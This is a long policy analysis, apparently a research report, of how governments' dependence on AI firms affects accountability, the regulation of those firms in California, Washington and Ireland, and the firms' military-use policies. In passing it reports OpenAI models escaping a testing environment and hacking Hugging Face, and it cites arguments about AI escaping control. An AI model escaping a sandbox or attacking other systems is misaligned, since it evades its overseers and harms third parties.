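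People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points (31%) more likely than people in the other neighbourhoods to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work. Taking part required time and money that mattered in such a poor city, so it is a better sign of engagement than survey answers. Weigel's 2020 study is the strongest evidence that taxing people makes them demand more from their government.

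In an experiment published in 2013, Laura Paler studied nearly 1,900 people in the Indonesian district of Blora. She encouraged some to think of the local budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and act against the district's leaders. But people also cared about wasted windfall money, especially once they had information about how the government spent it. A state funded by AI could therefore maintain some public pressure by publishing detailed accounts.

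Luis Martínez compared how Colombian municipalities use property tax and oil royalties. Municipalities receive more property tax when the authorities update the land register, and oil-producing ones receive more royalties when the world oil price rises. He found that extra tax revenue improved local education, health and water services more than the same amount in royalties did. The study was not an experiment, but neither the timing of register updates nor the world oil price has much to do with how good a particular mayor is.

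These studies support the idea that taxation creates accountability, although all three come from places with weak or young institutions. They also mostly show the effects of introducing a tax rather than ending one. People who have paid income tax and voted all their lives might keep demanding good government for many years after the tax ended, though their children might not. No experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

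The historical evidence is also mixed. Ross cites research suggesting that Jordan faced more pressure for political representation when the foreign aid it received and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. He also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that heavy taxes in the region had led to revolts but not to democracy.

### How AI differs from oil

Oil companies have to go where the oil is and pay the government for access, whereas AI firms usually come to a government as sellers, as *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out. This difference considerably limits the rentier argument, because for most countries AI is a cost and much of the profit goes abroad. A rentier income is available only to the few governments that host large enough developers, such as those of the United States and China, and to some that host chipmakers.

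AI firms can also move abroad, or at least move their profits there. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies transfer the ownership of software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. A government that could not tax these profits could not live on them, so it would not be a rentier state. If AI also reduced wages, people would earn less and the government would have less money to help them.

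The problem is smaller for a tax on sales, because the tax depends on where the customer is. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a levy on AI revenue earned in Britain raised 5% to 25% less once firms reduced supply, but higher rates still raised more money.

Much of the revenue from AI still comes from people's wages. Stock pay provides about 13% of California's income tax withholding, so the state has good reason to keep technology companies' employees happy, and they can vote, complain and leave. Oil workers' wages were never so important to a petrostate. But California also gets nearly half of its income tax from the top 1% of earners, which comes close to Beblawi's condition that only a few people produce the income. The immediate danger is that the government listens more to those few than to everyone else.

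South Korea's AI windfall comes from company profits. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which governments' revenues resemble those of resource states more than those of ordinary rich countries. In ordinary rich countries, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue on average in 2022. South Korea expects them to provide about 29% of its national tax revenue in 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because the average also counts local taxes and social security contributions, which the Korean total leaves out. South Korea also remains a lively democracy, and its chipmakers need skilled workers.

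There are two other ways AI could weaken the state's need for its people more than oil did. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to educate people for whatever comes next. Drago and Laine argue that AI gives rulers no such reason because it keeps improving. AI could also take away the bargaining power that specialised skills give workers. Political scientists have long thought a skilled and educated workforce helps bring about democracy, and oil states often grew rich without developing such a workforce. AI could make workers' skills less valuable in countries that already have a skilled workforce.

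Competition between developers could prevent much of this. If many firms sell similar models, prices fall and the gains go to the businesses and households that use the models. The government would then have to collect its revenue from a wide range of taxpayers, as it does now.

### Objections to the two works

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, doubts that AI will be concentrated at all, because people were already copying DeepSeek's models very cheaply. This is a good objection to the idea that a state could live on a few firms' profits, although the chips and data centres that run the models are much harder to copy. The post also says that nobody has explained why AI systems would collude against people. But a government could neglect its citizens without any such collusion, because its budget would depend less on them.

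Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that governments may care less about citizens whose work has no economic value. He expects power to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials, and sees little reason to think that these people would lose control too, provided that AI systems followed instructions. He points out that people would still own property, and that the state could tax AI income at more than 50% and share out the revenue.

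Jan Kulveit replied that this makes people more dependent on the state, because only the state can enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson asked how that would differ from today. Someone answered on Kulveit's behalf that a person who loses their savings can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This answer is convincing, because wages are a form of insurance against a bad government, and people who live entirely on dividends or benefits would not have it.

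Kulveit also argued that leaders could end up with only formal power. He compared them to the British king, who no longer controls the taxes that officials still collect in his name. Another reader objected that English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, rather than quietly. The example is weak support for Kulveit's argument, but ordinary citizens could lose their influence whether or not their leaders kept theirs.

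Critics of the intelligence curse have mostly disputed its timing. One wrote that an AI able to do every job would already be dangerous enough to kill people or escape control, so unemployment would be a minor concern. Another thought that economic incentives work slowly and that people were more likely to lose power through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. One of the essays' authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier once the economy no longer needs most people, but conceded that the essays mention propaganda only in passing. The point about coups is plausible, because a general strike would no longer hurt whoever had seized power.

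Davidson draws a more hopeful conclusion from the slow pace. If the change takes years, people can respond while they still have votes and wages to bargain with. That assumes they recognise it in time. A government with a large AI windfall would probably begin by cutting taxes and raising benefits, as several oil states did, and few voters would see a tax cut as a loss of power.

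## Does dependence make governments regulate AI firms less?

A government that would lose tax revenue or military strength if AI firms did badly has a reason to regulate them lightly. California and the US federal government both rely on AI firms more than they did in 2024. California has since tightened its rules, while the president has tried to stop states from setting their own. Dependence alone can't explain both responses, so it helps to separate the ways it could influence officials.

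### Four mechanisms

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that officials need companies to invest because investment brings jobs and voters punish governments for unemployment. A rule that companies dislike may lead them to invest less, even if nobody lobbies or complains. The sociologist Fred Block made a similar argument that year, but added that officials have more freedom in a war, when business confidence matters less, or in a depression, when it has already collapsed.

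A threat to leave is more specific, because the company warns officials that it will move if they adopt a particular rule. The threat should influence officials most when moving would let the company escape the rule, as with a tax on residents. It should influence them less when the rule covers everything sold in the state, because a company that moved would still have to obey it or give up its customers there.

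Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences the people who write and enforce its rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of voters each lose too little to fight it. Capture may therefore produce many rules, including ones that keep new competitors out.

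Officials may also hold back from regulating AI firms because they fear harming the armed forces or the wider economy. They might worry that a safety rule would delay a military system or cause share prices to fall, even if no company would leave.

| Mechanism | Where rules should be weakest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural power | Places where AI firms bring much of the investment and tax | Rules tighten as reliance grows |
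| Threat to leave | Rules that a company can escape by moving | Officials ignore the threat and the company stays |
| Regulatory capture | Subjects that few voters follow | Rules burden the largest firms most, against their wishes |
| Fear of wider harm | National governments, especially when markets look fragile | Officials punish a supplier that the armed forces rely on |

### California's retreat in 2024 and 2025

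In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test any model that cost more than $100 million to train, limit the risks they found, get outside audits and have a way to shut the model down. Newsom objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the use was dangerous. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*.

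Newsom's objection that SB 1047 singled out large models does not explain his veto very well. The objection has some merit, since a small model that helps decide medical treatment can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. But the bill dealt with catastrophes, and the largest models are the most likely to be capable of causing one. Newsom has since supported other rules that single out the largest developers, though his doubts about the bill may have been sincere.

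The state's economic interest was part of the debate. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that OpenAI had warned of businesses fleeing the state, and that Newsom had noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that the governor knew a healthy technology sector was "critical to paying for California's social safety net". This is almost exactly Lindblom's argument, though O'Boyle, as an industry lobbyist, has reason to want it to be true.

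Newsom described the pressure differently, saying that a decision like this depended on "who the last person on the call was". That suggests he was persuaded by people with access to him, many of whom he had known since he was mayor of San Francisco. He also signed 17 other AI bills in the weeks around the veto, so he was not protecting the industry from all regulation.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls it a compromise that demanded transparency instead of giving the state control. According to Manatt's *California Privacy and AI Roundup 2025*, the law incorporates the findings of the governor's expert working group, which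 supports the view that Newsom wanted a better bill rather than no bill.

SB 53 only partly fits Stigler's theory. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not protect them from smaller rivals. But the leading developers already published the kind of safety plans it requires, so complying cost them little.

Other bills fared worse in 2025. Wong's *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* (2025) reported that technology companies threatened to leave if politicians did not back down, and that activists believed the threat had worked. The second part of her article, *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (Los Angeles Times, 2025), adds that companies were reminding lawmakers that other states wanted their jobs and investment. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that might encourage self-harm.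 The legislator who introduced AB 1018, a bill against discrimination by automated tools, withdrew it on the eve of the legislature's adjournment after the industry raised concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). Of six bills on pricing algorithms, only one became law, CalMatters (2025) reported.

The activists had just lost, and it is easier to blame a defeat on an outside threat than on weak support. The threat to leave also made little sense for these bills. A chatbot company that moved to Texas would still have had to protect Californian children, and a company selling hiring software to Californian employers would still have had to check it for bias first. If the warnings changed votes, lawmakers were probably worried about losing jobs and investment in general. Ordinary lobbying could have produced the same result.

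### The attorney general's agreement with OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. OpenAI started as a non-profit, so he could have sued to stop it from turning its business into a company that could raise money more easily. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the plan failed, and OpenAI said it had no concrete plans to leave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California according to the Wall Street Journal*.

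The Journal later reported that Bonta had a lawsuit ready but did not file it. OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as the heart of California's economy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then told Bonta in a call that the company would neither leave nor sue if the state blocked the plan, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*. After the deal, Altman wrote on X that he had made clear that OpenAI, unlike other companies, would not threaten to leave if sued. That is some evidence against a threat, but Bonta almost certainly remembered the previous month's report, so Altman's assurance may not have removed the threat.

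The agreement (California Department of Justice, 2025) opens with a list of OpenAI's contributions to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. The list also includes a prediction that the new company will "generate material local and state tax revenue". Such recitals impose no obligations, and companies often ask for flattering ones, but tax revenue has no bearing on whether a charity's assets are safe. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), which announced the deal, lists OpenAI's commitment to remain in California among the concessions Bonta secured, next to safety and the protection of charitable assets. This is the clearest documentary sign that the state's economic interest entered a regulator's decision.

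The commitment is weak. OpenAI's directors may set it aside if their duties under Delaware law require it, and the company only has to give Bonta 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters. The money at stake was also small in 2025. If a tenth of that $1 billion had reached the state as tax, it would have been about 0.03% of a $352 billion budget. California depends much more on the industry as a whole than it depended on OpenAI.

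Bonta won more concessions on safety. A committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. In return, he agreed not to object to the restructuring. A coalition of more than 60 non-profits had wanted him to move OpenAI's assets to an independent charity, as happened with Blue Cross of California in the 1990s. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" because the two boards can share members, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Bonta would have held out for more if OpenAI had been based in another state.

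### California's turn in 2026

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than 13 months after signing the agreement. That July, OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

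Newsom had changed course too. In September he ordered state agencies to work out how to require outside evaluators and a kill switch, both of which SB 1047 would have introduced two years earlier. That month he also signed laws that require independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. He had vetoed an earlier version of the employment bill in 2025.

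The recommendations that his expert panel published in November go further than SB 1047. They would let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design AI. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, had told a state senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. To prevent such capture, the panel therefore proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

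California's reliance on the industry grew over the same period. Stock pay at technology companies rose to account for about 13% of the income tax withheld from wages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Venture capital produces tax revenue only when companies spend it on wages or investors sell at a profit, but a governor would still have had more reason to worry about investment in 2026 than in 2024.

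The political scientist David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), a history of American business lobbying, explains what Newsom did better than a simple theory of structural power, which predicts the opposite. Vogel found that companies lose political influence when the public takes growth for granted, and regain it when people worry about the economy. Pepper Culpepper added in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually win on technical subjects that voters ignore. Most Californians ignored AI safety in 2024, but they stopped ignoring it after the hacking incidents.

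The industry's position had also shifted. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would accept outside monitoring. Some of Newsom's measures therefore matched what the leading firms had already conceded, as one would expect if the firms had captured their regulators. Bonta's lawsuit and the proposed limits on AI research are harder to explain as capture.

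None of the November recommendations is law yet. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an order to help agencies prepare for the bills, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Companies influenced the 2025 bills most effectively late in the session, so California's willingness to regulate them will be tested when lawmakers settle the wording of the new bills.

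### Who can actually leave?

California voters also rejected a one-time 5% tax on the state's billionaires in November. Newsom opposed it because he thought it would drive wealthy people away, and it lost by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). A Stanford study found that billionaires who had already left, including Google's founders, had taken about $540 billion, or 30% of the total, out of the tax's reach, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*. Supporters, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, replied that venture funding in California had grown since the proposal appeared. Both claims may be true, because investors can leave the state without moving the companies they invest in.

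Safety rules are different because they are harder for AI developers to escape by leaving. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that developers could not move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state's laws can to some extent reach companies that merely do business there. He is campaigning for the plan, but his point about researchers is sound. A developer's most valuable employees have homes and families, and nearby competitors would hire them. A threat to build the next office elsewhere is more believable, and the state would lose future jobs even if current employees stayed.

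### Washington

The federal government gets a much smaller share of its revenue from AI firms than California does, yet it has done more to shield them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders failed to add a similar ban to that year's defence bill, and in December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. California's Attorney General Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to block state rules, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

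Revenue cannot explain this difference, but fear for the wider economy might. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. The 92% figure overstates the country's reliance on AI, because some of this spending had nothing to do with AI and much of the equipment came from abroad. But in November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that AI-related investment made up half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession.

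Borrowing has since made a reversal more dangerous. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A loss in one place could therefore spread to lenders who did not know they were exposed. This warning could lead a finance minister to resist any rule that might disappoint investors, but only if the minister expects regulation to cause a crash. It could equally persuade the minister to restrain the borrowing before it grows.

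Trump himself mentions China more than the economy. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His softer tone has not yet led to a binding rule. His main safety measure is still September's voluntary accord, under which companies are to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

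Competition with China is probably part of the explanation, but the administration has been inconsistent about it. It agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for 25% of the sales revenue, which helps Chinese developers more than a California reporting requirement would.

Ideology fits the timing better than dependence does. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office in January 2025, when the government relied on AI firms no more than it had the day before. But Republicans are divided on AI regulation. Almost every Republican senator voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws, and several Republican governors have defended their right to regulate AI. Dependence does not seem to have constrained Congress much either.

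### Ireland's longer record

Ireland has relied on a few foreign companies for much longer. It attracted them with a corporation tax rate of 12.5%, and in recent years ten companies have paid more than half of its corporation tax. Several are technology firms, including Apple, which opened a factory in Cork in 1980.

In August 2016 the European Commission ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid through favourable tax decisions, and ordered it to collect up to €13 billion plus interest. The €13 billion was about 1.8 times what Ireland raised from corporation tax that year. The Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, saying it had to defend its tax system and give businesses certainty. The EU's highest court ruled against Ireland and Apple in September 2024, so Ireland had to take the money.

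Lobbying isn't needed to explain the government's decision to appeal, though Apple surely made its views known. Ireland's corporation tax receipts, excluding the Apple money, rose from about €7 billion in 2016 to €28 billion in 2024. If the appeal helped keep the companies in Ireland, it was worth far more than €13 billion. But they stayed after Ireland lost, so the appeal may have been unnecessary. This is the best example of structural power in the record, because a government spent eight years trying to turn down €13 billion to reassure investors.

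Ireland's data regulator, the Data Protection Commission, eventually behaved differently, but it was slow at first. Since 2018 it has been the lead supervisor under EU privacy law for companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, such as Google, Meta and TikTok. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved.

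Other European regulators then made Ireland's data protection regulator impose larger fines. In 2021 a board of EU regulators made it reconsider a proposal to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million, and the fine became €225 million. In 2023 it fined Meta a record €1.2 billion, although it had originally proposed no fine. No other regulator objected to its later draft decisions, which led to fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. The companies have appealed against most of the large fines, and Ireland has collected only a small part of the money.

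The two cases may have turned out differently because a company can avoid Irish tax by moving its profits to another country, but must obey EU privacy law wherever it is based if it serves Europeans. The decision-makers also had different duties. Irish ministers had to balance a budget and attract investment, whereas the commission had neither duty and answered partly to regulators abroad. California has a similar division, since Newsom writes the state budget and Bonta does not. But Newsom's change of course shows that an elected leader can still act against a large taxpayer when voters are alarmed enough.

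### When dependence leads to more control

Dependence may also lead a government to regulate more strictly. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and Britain rescued their banks and then made them hold more capital, because they had learned how much a bank failure would harm the rest of the economy. The Pentagon applied a harsher version of this reasoning when it designated Anthropic, because officials relied too heavily on Claude to tolerate Anthropic's limits on its use.

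Bank rules were meant to protect the public from the industry's mistakes, while the Pentagon wanted a more obedient supplier. Dependence on AI firms could make a government demand military access, cheap computing or favourable treatment while doing nothing about the risks to the public. Federal policy in 2026 looks rather like this, with a voluntary accord on safety and compulsory terms for defence contracts.

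### How a study could separate the explanations

State legislatures considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, enough for researchers to compare states. Readers who did not know which state a bill came from could score its strictness when it was introduced and again when it passed or failed. Researchers would also need a measure of each state's reliance on AI firms, such as the share of income tax that comes from stock pay, and records of lobbying, donations and the party in power.

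The mechanisms would leave different patterns. If threats to leave matter most, bills that a company could escape by moving should be weakened more than bills that apply to any company with customers in the state. If capture matters most, bills should be weakened most where lobbying is heaviest, even in states that get little money from AI. If structural power matters, states that rely more on AI firms should have weaker bills, even after researchers account for lobbying and party.

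So much of the industry is in California that such a study would rest largely on one state, which cannot support a statistical conclusion. Counties that host data centres would provide more cases. Researchers could compare how strictly these counties regulate noise, water use and new buildings as data centres' share of county revenue rises.

Researchers could test motives more directly with an experiment. They could send the same draft bill to several hundred state legislators and their staff, with one randomly chosen paragraph about lost tax revenue, a company's threat to leave, the needs of the armed forces, or competition with China. A control group would get the bill alone. Differences in support would show which arguments persuade lawmakers, though a survey answer has fewer consequences for them than a real vote.

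A fall in AI share prices would test Vogel's account against Block's. Vogel's account predicts that states would regulate the industry less strictly as people began to worry about jobs. Block's suggests that a deep enough collapse would free officials to be stricter, because there would be little business confidence left to protect.

Even good data on bills would omit those that were never written. Lindblom thought structural power worked largely by leading officials to rule out some policies before anyone had to oppose them. Researchers could look for traces of these policies in early drafts and in interviews with former staff, who have less reason than serving politicians to hide what they were afraid to propose.

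## What does government dependence lead AI firms to do?

Most AI developers do not depend on government contracts for their income, yet they have loosened their rules on military use and sold to agencies at very low prices. Some developers and several of their investors have also spent large sums on elections. Developers have reason to please governments even without relying on contracts, because governments can help or harm them by far more than a contract is worth.

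### How much governments pay

Palantir is the exception among the large suppliers in how much of its revenue comes from governments. Palantir (2026) reported revenue of $2.31 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which $953 million, or 41%, came from the US government. Another $376 million came from abroad, some of it from public bodies such as Britain's National Health Service, so governments provided between 41% and 57% of the total. That quarter, American businesses paid Palantir more than the US government did for the first time, though only by $31 million.

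Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that government contracts provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two business customers account for about a fifth. The Pentagon was no longer a customer by then, but its contract was never worth more than about $100 million a year, roughly 1% of the $9 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at the end of 2025.

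OpenAI and Google each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, which the table uses as a rough guide to their government revenue. It assumes that the Pentagon paid the whole sum in a single year. Total revenue comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* and, for Google's parent Alphabet, from ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка Google Cloud подскочила на 82 %* (2026).

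| Firm | Total revenue | Government income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $2.3 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $953 million from the US government | 41% |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Contracts with government agencies | Under 1% |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year | Up to $200 million | 0.4% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $119.8 billion, second quarter of 2026 | Up to $200 million | 0.04% |

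The figures for OpenAI and Google are too low because they omit cloud contracts and the classified deals of 2026. But a quarter of the $9 billion military cloud contract that Google shares with three other companies would be less than 0.5% of Alphabet's annual revenue, even if it were all paid in one year.

A government can harm AI companies far more than its share of their revenue would suggest. The US government provided under 1% of Anthropic's revenue when the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two of the company's models in June 2026. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene.

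### What else a government can offer

Government work may help a developer win private customers. CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* reported in March 2026 that large companies often treat sensitive public contracts as a sign that a supplier is reliable. Conversely, Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

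The designation has not stopped Anthropic's growth. Its run-rate revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, rose from about $19 billion in early March 2026 (Small, 2026, *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months*) to $81 billion by the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). The company might have grown faster without the designation, but it evidently doesn't need the Pentagon's approval to find customers.

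Developers also need land, electricity and permits for data centres. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025 sped up federal permits for large projects. A data centre can qualify because it protects national security or because its owner is investing at least $500 million. Most big AI data centres would meet the investment threshold, so the order rewards size more than usefulness to the armed forces.

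Export policy is a clearer example of a shared interest. President Biden had restricted chip sales to the Gulf states, but in May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow exports of American AI technology to them in return for investment. OpenAI announced a data centre project in Abu Dhabi that month. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that an adviser to Anthropic argued against the Gulf deal. Four months later, the company's executives were in Washington to press for export controls, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025).

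In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI came close to explicitly proposing to trade cooperation for lighter rules. It suggested that developers work voluntarily with the federal government and receive relief from state AI laws, and it justified this by the need to stay ahead of China. *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* (Chen, Park and Pasternack, 2025) argues that companies can shield themselves from oversight by becoming essential to national defence. Anthropic's experience is strong evidence against this, because the government treated it more harshly than any of its rivals even though it was the only developer on the Pentagon's classified networks.

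AI firms' hope of a government rescue is harder to document, because they have little to gain from admitting it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. She soon retracted the remark, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

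On 29 October 2026, progressive members of the House introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies, though *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that nobody had formally proposed one. A future government might find a bailout hard to refuse. AI companies' shares produced nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic, and Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would suffer too.

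### How developers changed their rules

Three companies relaxed their restrictions on military use within 13 months.

| Company and date | Earlier rule | New rule | Defence work before | Defence work after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No use that harms people, and no use to "develop or use weapons" | Cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, December 2024; Pentagon contract, mid-2025 |
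| Meta, 4 November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same ban, with an exception for US security agencies and their contractors | Partners such as Lockheed Martin, announced the same day | Headset for soldiers with Anduril, May 2025 |
| Google, 4 February 2025 | No weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law | Share of the military cloud contract of 2022 | Pentagon contract, July 2025; classified deal, April 2026 |

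Anthropic loosened its policy in the same period. In June 2024 it began to make exceptions for selected government agencies, for example by allowing lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. It partnered with Palantir five months later.

Each company had some defence ties before it changed its rules and won larger or more sensitive work afterwards. Google was already selling cloud services to the Pentagon, so its old pledge had not kept it out of military business. OpenAI won its Pentagon contract about a year and a half after changing its rules. The delays between rule changes and contracts fit the idea that companies wanted to become eligible for future work, but the contracts were worth too little to have been the main attraction.

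Chen and colleagues link the change to Donald Trump's return to office, but the dates only partly support this. OpenAI rewrote its policy ten months before the November 2024 election, and Meta announced its exception the day before the vote. Partnerships with defence companies did multiply after the election, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all announcing one within six weeks.

Meta may have had a more immediate reason. Days before its announcement, Reuters reported that researchers with links to China's military were using Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta could do little to stop them from downloading it, and its ban mainly restricted those who complied with it, including the US government.

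OpenAI described its new policy as a set of simpler principles and said that some national security uses fitted its mission. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* gave a broader reason for the company's government discounts, saying that public servants "should have access to the best AI tools available". Google's executives wrote in February 2025 that democracies should lead in developing AI. Anthropic told investors that it was committed to working with free societies because authoritarian governments could use AI for mass surveillance. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, appealed to Silicon Valley's history of supplying the military during the Cold War, which he said the industry was "hoping to return to".

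The belief that democracies need the best tools is probably sincere in many cases, and there is a serious argument for it, since a democracy that refused to use AI could lose a war to a dictatorship that used it. But the belief only explains why a company sells to the armed forces, not what terms it should accept. Anthropic and Google both held it, yet Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while Google promised to help adjust its safety filters. The belief also happens to favour the companies that hold it, because it supports selling their own products.

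### What employees could still change

Google made its weapons pledge as a concession to its staff. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven in 2018, and that June the company left the project and adopted the pledge. It has since been less willing to make such concessions. When employees protested in April 2024 against Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed dozens of them. In 2026 hundreds of employees asked the chief executive to refuse classified work, but Google still signed the deal.

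Neither protest stopped a contract, but protest achieved more at OpenAI than at Google. OpenAI strengthened its clause on surveillance within days of the open letter in support of Anthropic, though customers had also started a boycott, so the change was not due to staff alone. OpenAI may have had more to fear from its staff than Google did, because it is a much smaller company and its researchers could easily find work at Anthropic, whose stand they admired.

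### What other firms learned from Anthropic

OpenAI defended Anthropic in public while taking over its work. It reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day the government expelled Anthropic. *OpenAI Inks Deal With Pentagon Amid Anthropic Clash* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Altman asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer and called for both sides to "de-escalate". OpenAI also said it did not know why Anthropic had been unable to reach a similar deal, according to *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (Outlook Business, 2026).

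An agreement Google signed two months later lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to finanzen.at's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). Fourteen months before the agreement, Google still promised not to build weapons.

The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic may not have frightened the other firms into signing. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" standard in January, before the dispute became public, and Google had dropped its own pledge a year earlier. Google's executives might well have accepted the same terms even if the Pentagon had parted from Anthropic amicably.

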